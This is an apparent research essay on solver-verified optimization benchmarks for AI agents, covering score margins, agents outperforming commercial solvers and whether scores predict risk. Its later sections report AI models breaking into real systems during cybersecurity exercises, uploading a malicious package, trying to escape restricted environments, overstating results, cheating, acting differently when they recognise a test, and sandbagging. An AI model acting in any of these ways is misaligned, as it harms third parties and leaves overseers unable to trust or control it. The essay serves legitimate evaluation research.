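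### How far off a score could be

For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-5.2-pro's 65% score on the 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Its one-point lead over GPT-5.2 amounts to two tasks. For a single kind of task, with only 20 tasks, the same score would have a margin of error of 21 points.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random draw from one large pool. *ConstraintBench* always has exactly 20 tasks of each kind, so for new tasks in the same mix the margin is smaller, about 5 points. For planning problems in general, the margin is far larger, because the sample is then only ten kinds of problem, and GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility on them ranges from 0% to 100%. The margin would be about 25 points if the ten kinds had been chosen at random. They weren't, so this is only a rough guide, but we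 clearly can't use the 65% figure to predict how the model would do on an eleventh kind.

Counting instances instead of tasks can make a score look too precise. *FrontierOR* reports its 39% over 900 large instances, which would give a margin of error of 3 points if the instances were independent. But the same program is run on all five instances of a task, so one forgotten constraint can make all five fail. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 180 independent results and the margin would be 7 points. The true margin is between 3 and 7 points.

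### Comparing agents on the same instances

Two agents whose scores each have a margin of error of 7 points can still be compared more precisely if they are tested on the same instances. A generator makes this easy, because the same seeds produce the same instances for every agent. An unusually hard draw then lowers both scores, and only instances that one agent solves and the other fails affect the difference between them.

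Suppose a new agent solves b tasks that the old one failed, and fails c tasks that the old one solved, out of n. The difference in their success rates is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, when given nine detailed guides written by optimization experts, solved eight tasks it had failed without them and failed twelve it had solved. Its score fell by 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guides help or harm. The margin would have been 13 points if the two runs had used different sets of 107 tasks.

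In the main results of *ORAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 solves 38 tasks (35.51%) and Claude Opus 4.6 solves 37 (34.58%). A one-task lead is too small to be convincing, whichever tasks each one solved. Even if one agent solved every task that the other did, it would need to solve at least six more before chance became an unlikely explanation (the probability of six wins and no losses between equal agents, or the reverse, is 2/64, or 3%). The two models also ran in different harnesses, so even a large difference would not show which model was better.

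CORAL improved results on 22 tasks and worsened them on seven, and a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is stronger evidence than its two-point lead over the other revision systems.

### Running the same agent again

An agent that repeats the same task may get a different result, and adding instances or sharing seeds doesn't measure how much the results vary. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, Azam measured this variation in July 2026 on KIRO, an unpublished problem from a student competition. The task is to design fiber networks for Grenoble, Nice and Paris with as little cable as possible. Each agent had 30 minutes, with and without a "goal" mode that is meant to keep it working until it meets a stated aim. The table shows the total cable length.

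| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 32,197 | 32,516 | 32,446 | 32,386 |
| Claude Fable 5, goal mode | 31,934 | 32,324 | 35,178 | 33,145 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 33,581 | 35,539 | 33,663 | 34,261 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, goal mode | 39,371 | 32,703 | 33,313 | 35,129 |

With GPT-5.6-Sol, the first pair of runs alone would suggest that goal mode makes the network 17% longer, and the second alone that it makes it 8% shorter. Azam notes that goal mode did better in four of the six pairs but had the worse mean for both models, because it occasionally went badly wrong. However, the runs are paired only by number. Every run uses the same three cities, so one agent's second run has no particular connection to another's.

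Without goal mode, all three of Claude Fable 5's networks were shorter than all three of GPT-5.6-Sol's. If the models were equally good, one model's three networks would still all be shorter than the other's one time in ten. More runs would settle which model is better on these three cities, but not whether it would also do better on another city, such as Lyon, because every run used the same instance.

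Results vary most on industrial problems. Ma and colleagues used VERAS to place computing jobs in two Chinese data centers and cut the peak traffic between them to 1,111 gigabits per second, 10% below the result of Codex alone. Another VERAS run cut it only to 1,567, 27% above Codex's result.

Li and colleagues ran one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, three times on all 107 tasks. It passed an average of 29 tasks per run. It passed 47 at least once but only 14 in all three runs, and the 14 matter more to a company that needs a new roster every week. Each pair of runs had different results on an average of 22 tasks. GPT-5.4's results changed on 20 tasks when it had the expert guides, but running it again without them might have changed as many.

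The same disagreement limits what we can conclude from the VERAS result. If VERAS and Codex differed on 22 tasks, a net gain of eight would mean 15 wins and seven losses. Equally good agents would split 22 tasks at least that unevenly 13% of the time.

The three runs also show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. With n tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average score is

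(B + W/r)/n,

where B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W how much the result varies when the agent repeats a task. The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro give about 0.095 for B and 0.103 for W, so the choice of tasks and the luck of the run contribute about equally to a single-run score. The 95% margins for its 27% pass rate are then:

| Design | Total runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
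| 107 tasks, one run each | 107 | 8.4 points |
| 107 tasks, three runs each | 321 | 6.8 points |
| 321 tasks, one run each | 321 | 4.9 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 107 tasks would leave a margin of 5.8 points. To estimate the average score, it is therefore better to run new instances than to repeat old ones. New instances are easy to produce with a generator, but adding them to a benchmark like *ORAgentBench* takes a lot of work because people review every task by hand.

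## Agents that outperform the reference solver

A score based on a solver's result assumes the solver did at least as well as the agent. That assumption no longer holds for some large problems. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, researchers gave Claude agents only open-source tools and asked them to improve on schedules produced by commercial solvers.

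### A job shop with 100,000 operations

The study's largest instances come from a family of ten in the style of Taillard's. In each one, 100 jobs visit 1,000 machines, for a total of 100,000 operations. The best schedule previously known for the first instance took 533,080 units of time and was found by OptalCP, a commercial scheduling solver, in a three-hour run with 16 parallel workers. A program written by a Claude agent found a schedule of 525,515, 1.4% shorter. No schedule can be shorter than 522,298, because the longest job takes that long even if it never waits.

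The agent that wrote the program began with four conventional solvers, and the best of them reached only 592,865. After 42 minutes it changed the formulation. The machines in this instance are idle about 90% of the time, but each job is busy 91 to 99% of the time, so the jobs have hardly any time to spare. The agent therefore fixed a target schedule length and looked for any schedule that met it.

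Suppose a job's operations take 4, 3 and 3 hours, and the target is 12 hours. The job has 2 hours to spare, so its operations must start between hours 0 and 2, 4 and 6, and 7 and 9. If every operation starts within its window, every job finishes on time. The program also keeps each job's operations in order, because the windows alone would let the second operation start at hour 4 while the first, begun at hour 2, is still running. Two jobs may still need the same machine at once, so the program shifts the conflicting operations until no conflicts remain. Then it lowers the target and starts again. The first version found a schedule of 540,999 within about a minute, and a faster version reached 527,000 half an hour later. The whole session lasted 102 minutes and cost $10.07.

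The researchers recovered the program from the session's log and ran it unchanged on all ten instances, and it improved on the best known schedule for each. On two instances the new schedule was exactly as long as the longest job, which proves that it is optimal. The researchers also ran two commercial solvers, IBM's CP Optimizer and Hexaly, on the same workstation with the same 30-minute limit. The table shows how far above the lower bound each solver's best of three runs ended across the ten instances.

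| Solver | 1 core | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | 0.0–1.8% | 0.0–1.6% |
| CP Optimizer | 3.7–5.8% | 2.6–5.3% |
| Hexaly | 2.7–4.4% | 2.4–4.2% |

Even the worst run of the agent's program beat the best run of either commercial solver on every instance. But the comparison leaves out the 102 minutes of development the agent spent tailoring its program to one kind of instance. The commercial solvers used standard models and default settings, and an expert who spent the same time adapting them might have gotten better results. Real factory problems are less regular than these instances, so they may offer less structure to exploit.

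### Autonomous and assisted runs

In an autonomous session, the agent received a task description and a target, then worked for up to five hours without human input. Agents attempted the first instance in 16 such sessions in August 2026 and produced a valid schedule in 15. Claude Opus 5 beat the old record in five of its six sessions, although one of those five started from an earlier session's code. Claude Sonnet 5 did not beat the record in any of its ten sessions.

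In an assisted run, the researchers set goals, gave feedback, supplied papers and managed the computers, but wrote no solver code. One assisted agent worked on a problem in which two robots carry jobs between machines in a factory. On the largest of the ten MKT instances, it noticed that both robots were almost never idle, so it treated the task mainly as a routing problem. Its program beat the best valid published result on seven of the ten instances.

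The same program did poorly on the 21 Chambers–Barnes instances, where processing takes much longer than transport and the machines are the bottleneck. A published approach based on CP Optimizer did better on 20 of them and tied on the other.

The researchers then gave agents all the earlier programs and schedules and asked them to solve as many instances to optimality as possible, without suggesting any methods. In 24 hours, one agent closed two more of the ten large job shops and shortened the first instance's schedule slightly, to 525,389. Success depended heavily on luck. When the agent set the target at the lower bound, one run in 34 succeeded on each of the two instances it closed, and none of 58 succeeded on a third.

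### Published results that no schedule can match

Four published results for the MKT instances are shorter than any possible schedule. Earlier lower bounds included only the trips on which a robot carries a job. They omitted the empty trips back to the loading station, which are necessary because every job starts there and none returns. With 20 jobs and two robots, the robots must make at least 18 of these trips. Including them raises the bound for the largest instance, MKT10, from 386.8 to 456. Claude Opus 5.5 derived the new bound, and the researchers re-implemented it and confirmed the values with two solvers.

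The new lower bound for MKT04 is 235, so the schedule lengths of 213 and 225 reported in two papers can't be correct for the distributed file. The paper that reported 225 probably used different data, since its published lower bound doesn't match the file either. A benchmark that used 213 as its reference would mark the agent's schedule of 238 as 12% too long, when it is at most 1.3% too long. Two other published schedules, both for MKT05, assign an operation to a machine that cannot perform it. A benchmark should therefore accept a published value as a reference only if it comes with a schedule that passes the checker.

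### Open problems in solver libraries

Agents have also solved problems that general-purpose solvers had failed to solve for years. Rybin (*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, 2026) selected ten open problems from MIPLIB and ten each from two other libraries, QPLIB for quadratic problems and SDPLIB for problems over matrices. A single GPT-6.2 Astra agent worked on each problem for about 30 minutes on average. Rybin prompted it to find and prove the best possible bounds using its own specialized algorithms. It solved all ten SDPLIB problems.

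Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists five of the MIPLIB results. The agent proved optimality on three problems in 11, 20 and 34 minutes. The 20-minute proof showed that 208 was the optimal value for a packing problem. Gurobi had found a solution with that value in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but had not proved it optimal. On the fourth problem, the agent improved both the solution and the bound in 150 minutes without closing the gap, and on the fifth it made no progress in the same time.

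Rybin concludes that one agent outperforms all human-designed software. The results are strong evidence that an agent can beat a general-purpose solver by designing a method for one problem, as in the job shop. They are weaker evidence that agents beat specialized human methods. An open problem in MIPLIB is one that nobody has reported solving, which doesn't mean that experts have tried every approach. According to Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records*, a conventional local-search solver also set new best known values on ten open instances. Rybin allowed internet access, and in a few cases the optimal solution had already appeared in papers outside the libraries.

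Rybin notes that Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks before the post, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. The number of solved problems is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute was used, because 300 agents can try many more approaches than one.

### Matching specialists with a single prompt

Agents can also compete with specialized methods on smaller problems. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested four models on inventory control, queueing and assortment optimization (choosing which products to offer). Each model received a plain description of a type of problem, with no hints about methods. It had an hour of computing time and Python's numerical libraries, but no solver such as Gurobi. It had to return a single algorithm for all instances of that type, and the algorithm had 30 seconds to prepare a solution for each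 one.

GPT-5.6-Sol matched or beat the best method from the source papers on almost every instance. How far it could win depended on whether that method was already optimal:

| Type of problem | Best existing method | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering from two suppliers | Exact | −0.03% |
| Small queueing network | Exact | 0.00% |
| Stocking a shop that loses unserved customers | Exact on 6 of 19 instances | 1.27% |
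| Production line that jobs re-enter | Policy trained for each instance | 5.00% |
| Warehouse supplying ten stores | Tuned rule | 11.21% |

Part of the improvement may come from gaps in the reference methods. For the shop, GPT-5.6-Sol's algorithm estimates how much stock will remain when the next order arrives, then orders enough to reach a target, with an adjustment for uncertainty. Without that adjustment, the algorithm is a known rule that the source paper did not include in its comparison. The algorithms also performed much worse when the type of problem was too broad, as when Baek asked for a single algorithm for all queueing networks.

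On the six shop instances with a known optimum, the algorithm from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had costs 30 to 79% above the optimum. The algorithm from GPT-5.6-Sol, released less than eight months later, had costs at most 0.14% above it. On one instance, its estimated cost was 0.03% below the optimum. This doesn't indicate cheating, because Baek estimated the costs by simulation, and sampling error can put an estimate slightly below the true cost. A grader that flags impossible scores has to allow for this error.

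### Ceilings and outdated references

If several agents find every proved optimum, the test can no longer rank them, though it can still show whether a new model has become worse. Larger instances can separate the agents again, but when the solver can't prove the optimum, an agent may beat the reference. In the job shop example, the reference is the old record of 533,080, and a score capped at 1 would give the agent's better result of 525,515 the same mark as that record. Planted instances have a known optimum at any size, but they can contain clues to the solution.

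**Scoring against a bound.** No valid answer can beat a proved bound, so the score needs no cap. The score then depends on both how far the agent's answer is from the optimum and how far the bound is from it. For example, the agent's schedule for MKT10 takes 499 units, which is 29% above the old bound and 9.4% above the new one. A weak bound doesn't change the ranking on a single instance, because every agent is scored against the same bound. But instances with weak bounds can dominate an average over many instances. Benchmark maintainers should therefore keep the bounds fixed within each version and save the submitted answers, so that they can rescore them all when a bound improves.

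**Asking for proofs.** The agent can also supply the bound, as in Rybin's experiment. The score is then the gap between the agent's solution and its own bound, and the grader needs only a program that checks both. In the delivery example, an agent that submits the 16-block tour and the five values from the hand proof has a gap of zero. If it submits the same tour but argues only that each of the five legs takes at least 3 blocks, its bound is 15 and its gap is 1/15, or 6.7%.

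Requiring a proof tests how well an agent can prove a result as well as find one, and the two abilities can differ. In the job-shop study, the agents shortened the schedules for all ten large instances without raising any of their lower bounds. A company that needs tomorrow's delivery route may not care about the proof. The designer also has to specify a proof format that a program can check. Proof logs suit a solver's steps, but the agent in Rybin's experiment also used its own mathematical arguments, which it would have to write in a formal language. An agent could then lose marks for failing to formalize a correct argument.

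**Comparing agents with each other** requires neither an optimum nor a bound. On the first job-shop instance, every schedule from Claude Opus 5 was shorter than every schedule from Claude Sonnet 5. If the models were equally good, a split this clean in Opus's favor would occur only about once in 2,000 times, even excluding the Opus session that started from earlier code. This is good evidence that Opus is better on this instance, but it doesn't show how far either model is from the optimum. The comparison also can't reveal an improvement that all the agents miss.

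Using the best known answer as the reference gives a more familiar percentage, but every new record lowers earlier scores. The reference can change within weeks. On November 9, while the researchers were finishing their study, someone reported flexible job-shop schedules that matched four of the agents' best results and beat four others.

**Tightening the time limit.** When several agents find equally good answers, a shorter time limit can show which finds them faster. The agent's job-shop program can beat the old record in about five seconds on one core if it starts with a suitable target. A designer has to limit the time for both writing and running a program, as Baek did, because an agent could otherwise spend days preparing a program that finishes in seconds.

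The score then depends on the hardware and on how well the agent uses it. In the job-shop sessions, the agent could use four processors, but the system displayed the host computer's 32 hardware threads. The best session started 28 processes, and each ran at about a tenth of its normal speed. The researchers later ran twelve copies of the program for 30 minutes, each with a full core, and all twelve beat the session's result.

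Banning commercial solvers does little to limit an agent that can write its own, as the job-shop and inventory results show. A ban on all code makes even modest instances difficult again, but the score then measures reasoning without tools. It is also impractical for the largest problems, because the agent would have to write out 100,000 starting times itself.

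## What the scores say about risks from agents in real use

An agent that can beat a commercial solver on a job-shop scheduling problem with 100,000 operations is useful to a factory. To conclude from its score that it is also more dangerous, one must show that the score reflects skill at optimization, that this skill accompanies general competence, that this competence includes the ability to cause serious harm, and that this ability makes harm more likely in practice.

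The chain from score to harm can be weak even if each step is fairly reliable. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 at each of the four steps, and each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The correlation between the score and the likelihood of harm is then 0.7^4 = 0.24, so the score accounts for only about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in that likelihood between agents. The 0.7 is illustrative, and the true correlation for the last step may be close to zero.

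### From a score to general competence

The first step has the best support. A high score shows that the agent can solve problems of that kind with the tools it had, provided the instances are new, the checker applies every rule, and nobody has tampered with the grader.

There is good reason to expect the skill to extend to other work, since much ordinary work involves planning under constraints, from staffing a hospital to dividing a limited number of chips between experiments. In the longer tests, agents also read files, write programs and look for their own mistakes, as they would in many office jobs. The skill could also help with large harmful projects, which need logistics too.

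No one seems to have published a correlation between scores on solver-verified tasks and a general measure of capability. Two such measures are the index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks and the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time.

A raw correlation between these scores and performance at other work would mean little. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate if the sample covers several years of models. It is more informative to compare models of similar general ability and see whether the better schedulers also do better at other work.

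The general measures are imprecise too. Epoch AI gives the GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126.2 (range 120.8 to 130.1) and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, a score of 128.8 (range 124.2 to 130.7), so the two ranges overlap. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6-Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyze the runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

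Even a high score on a general index doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

### Requirements the agent has to find out

In the delivery example, the agent receives every rule. Clients often leave some out, as the simulated client does in *OR-License*, where the agent can ask it questions at any time. The simulated client has a fixed list of facts, reveals at most three per question and gives no advice on methods. A hidden checker then checks the agent's plan against all the client's requirements. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models five times on each task. The table shows five of the models, and its overall score counts an infeasible plan as zero.

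| Model | Feasible | Quality of feasible plans (expert = 100%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

When the agents produced a feasible plan, it was about as good as the expert's. The models differed mainly in how often they produced one. For Grok 4.6, infeasible plans account for about 86% of the gap between its overall score and the expert's. A test that measured only the quality of feasible plans would therefore miss most of the difference between these agents.

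The agents asked most of their questions too early. Depending on the model, 87 to 98% came before the agent had written any solver code, and only 11 to 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix. Later questions could be much more productive. When Hy4 preview had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a question about a visible fault is more likely to lead to a fix than a general request for the rules. But the difference suggests that agents should go back to the client more often.

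Agents can also misjudge what kind of problem they have. In one *Opti-Agent-Bench* task, they must cut rolls of material to fill orders that arrive during the day with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes. Waste is the least important of the four objectives, although the task looks like a textbook exercise in minimizing it. Fetching a roll from storage takes 30 minutes, so a good plan holds some orders back until several can share a roll. According to *Opti-Agent-Bench*, the textbook method often moves rolls two to three times as much as necessary.

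Another task in *Opti-Agent-Bench* shows that people can disagree about what counts as a good answer. The agent has to find the best way to divide 12 people into two groups. There are only 2,048 ways to do it, so a program can try them all, and a solver-based checker would give the result full marks. But the benchmark gives this approach at most 2 out of 5 for modeling, because its rubric requires a mathematical relaxation that also works for larger groups.

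Trying every division is sensible for 12 people but useless for 60, who can be divided in about 6 × 10^17 ways. Whether the low mark is fair depends on whether the client will ever need to divide 60 people. The marks also depend partly on a language model, which judges about 40% of the checkpoints across the benchmark.

*Opti-Agent-Bench* also cites poor transfer between optimization benchmarks. Models fine-tuned to formulate optimization problems scored 80 to 95% on older benchmarks but 0 to 5.5% on MIPLIB-NL, which describes real industrial problems in words. These models were fairly small and narrowly trained, so the drop may be smaller for leading models.

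In 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review of the same code and found a related gap in software. On 18 tasks from open-source projects, agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before the projects could easily have used it.

### One model, two kinds of work

GPT-5.6-Sol did extremely well on Baek's inventory and queueing problems in August 2026. Two months later, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported how well it could invent a way to train language models. The study compared the agents' work with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced that method.

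Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". GPT-5.6-Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, although the agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

GPT-5.6-Sol doesn't always seem to need precise instructions. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a rather vague prompt (post-training turns a raw language model into a usable one). That job can rely on known methods, while the Epoch AI study required a new one.

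Feedback probably matters as well. An agent can simulate an ordering policy in seconds, try hundreds of variants and keep the best. A training experiment is slow and expensive, so the agent gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. The agent also has to decide what is worth testing, and GPT-5.6-Sol is weak at this even in operations work. In *OR-License*, it formed no testable hypothesis in 41% of the situations that called for an investigation.

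The Epoch AI study covers only one invention, which Epoch AI could choose only because it had worked. Most human attempts to improve training presumably fail, so 15% of a published success is not the same as 15% of a typical researcher's output. Still, a prediction of the result based on the inventory scores would have been badly wrong.

For risk, the overstatement is more worrying than the 15%. The score doesn't measure honesty because the checker doesn't use the agent's claims, but a manager without a checker has to rely on them. Test designers could measure honesty with almost no extra work by asking the agent for its plan's objective value and its confidence that the plan is feasible, then comparing both with the checker's result.

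### From competence to the ability to cause harm

An agent's skill at optimization adds little to what people with bad intentions already have. The CP-SAT solver is free, and anyone can use it to plan deliveries of dangerous goods. An agent would help a group that has no one who can formulate the problem, but poor scheduling is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building a weapon.

Developers judge a model's dangerous abilities with tests in the relevant field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A routing score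 seems unlikely to show which of these levels a model has reached.

Even with specialized tests, the final decision takes a lot of judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such decisions "ultimately a function of vibes". Mowshowitz accepts most of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 but disputes the company's decision that the model is still below a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

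### Capability and conduct

An agent's abilities and its choices are separate questions, and some of the best evidence for this comes from tests that went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

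Claude Mythos 5 needed persistence and improvisation, but not optimal planning, to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to register. It tried and failed to pay for a phone number, then eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

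Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Capability scores measure neither. Claude Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests, but in a simulated version of the PyPI exercise it took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Operations scores don't track conduct either. Gemini 3.8 Flash came third in *OR-License* and had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

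The 82% and 33% come from tests in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke harm, so they do not estimate how the models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has asked the model to attack anything, but its own results give some reason for doubt. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, although Mythos 5.1 never did.

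Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Solver-verified tasks could help here. A designer could give an agent the impossible 15-block delivery task and the ability to edit the order database, but instruct it not to make changes. Deleting stop E would make the task possible, so the test would measure whether the agent admits failure or deletes a customer's order.

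### Models that recognize a test

Such a test is informative about real use only if the agent behaves as it would at work. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card has little or no information about how the model's behavior changed as a result.

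Agents may also recognize tests most often where doing so most undermines the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The share was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical conduct.

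The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

In Anthropic's simulations, by contrast, the models took severely harmful actions only after saying that the situation was fake in some way. So a model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, and testers can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to the measured rate.

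### Deliberate underperformance

Any model would recognize the five-point delivery map as a test. This does little harm if the agent still does its best, but the agent might sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on possible sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities.

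From a proved optimum, we can tell that an agent's 20-block tour is 4 blocks too long, but not whether the agent could have found a shorter one.

The checker is more useful because, if the agent works by running code, the tester can extract every tour from the transcript and recompute its length. This can show that an agent found a 16-block tour but submitted a 20-block one, whether on purpose or because of a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the optimum for this, but an agent can avoid leaving such evidence by stopping its search early.

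On questions with two possible answers, a score well below chance is another clue. Suppose a solver has established that 50 of 100 maps have a tour within a given limit, and the agent has to say which ones. Guessing gets about 50 answers right, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that gets only 30 right is four standard deviations below that, which would hardly ever happen by chance. It may know the answers and be avoiding them. But it may also have misread the question or used the wrong format, as probably happened in *NPHardEval*.

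The best way to test for deliberate underperformance is to change only the stakes. A tester can give the agent the same 200 instances in two separate sessions and mention in one that developers will restrict any model that scores above 50%. Suppose the agent solves 40 instances only without the warning and 15 only with it. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 7 points by the formula for paired comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that suspects the comparison could still hide its ability by doing equally badly in both sessions.

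All these methods detect sandbagging on delivery problems, where a model has little reason to do it. An agent that does its best at routing may still hold back in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. A tester could check for this more directly by presenting the same numbers in a harmless story and a dangerous one, since the optimum is the same in both. But Pellegrino and Mauro found that wording alone can change scores considerably, and safety filters might block the dangerous version. The tester would need several harmless stories to see how much scores normally vary.

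### What a low score can rule out

Ordinary technical problems also cause low scores. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the public part of an ARC reasoning test rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers changed only the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted older actions, while the new one kept the reasoning and condensed old material.

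Safeguards can also make a model score below its ability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. A low score for Fable, the public version, may therefore understate what approved Mythos users, or someone who stole the weights, could do.

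Even if an agent fails every task, it might occasionally succeed at similar ones. Suppose it fails all of n tasks. The highest success rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 107 tasks, the size of *ORAgentBench*, p is 2.8%. A company would never use an agent that succeeds so rarely. An attacker who can make 100,000 attempts might be happy with 2,800 successes.

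A low score can support the narrow conclusion that an agent, with the tools and budget it was given, is unreliable at this kind of problem. It is evidence against a dangerous ability only if the harm requires solving such problems and the testers have tried hard to get the agent's best performance. The break-ins at Anthropic did not require solving such problems, so a poor scheduling score would have given no reassurance about them.

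### A study that would measure transfer

To find out whether solver-verified scores predict anything beyond general ability, researchers could test many agents on generated optimization problems, a general capability index, and real work.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Agents | 60 models, six from each of ten developers, with the same harness, tools and budget |
| Predictor | Share of 300 new instances solved to within 1% of a proved optimum |
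| Control | The Epoch AI index |
| Main outcome | Share of 40 commissioned projects that a client accepts without knowing which agent did the work |
| Second outcome | Share of 50 impossible tasks in which the agent breaks a stated rule or reports a false success |

Half of the projects should not involve optimization, since otherwise the study would show only that scheduling tests predict performance on scheduling work. Each project needs some requirements that the agent can learn only by asking. The researchers should name the main comparison in advance, so that they can't pick the most favorable one afterwards.

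The number to estimate is the partial correlation, r, between the solver-verified score and the acceptance rate among agents with the same general index. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 4

independent agents, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 30 agents for a correlation of 0.5 and 86 for a correlation of 0.3.

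Models from the same developer resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models. If ten developers each have six models, and the correlation within each group is 0.2, the 60 models provide about as much information as 60/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 30 independent ones. Ten developers is a realistic number, since the eleven models in *OR-License* came from ten.

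Chance variation in project outcomes would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. With 40 projects and one run of each, an agent's acceptance rate has a standard error of up to 8 points. If the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, about the same as that of the feasibility rates in *OR-License*, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as roughly 0.5. The study could therefore detect a strong relationship but not a modest one. Even if the measured correlation were zero, the true one could be as high as about 0.37. The study would also need 2,400 client reviews, which would take one person more than a year at an hour each.

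Generated tests need no human judges, so a correlation near 0.5 would make them a cheap early indicator of competence. If the correlation were near zero, that would be a reason to leave them out of risk assessments and use them only to choose planning software.

The impossible tasks would give a first measure of conduct, though the agents might have recognized that they were being tested. Measuring conduct in real use would take far more data. Suppose one agent causes a serious incident in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and another in 2 of every 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 sessions with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they would have to recognize the incidents. Only developers and large customers have records on that scale. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found no incidents of similar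 severity beyond the four it already knew about.
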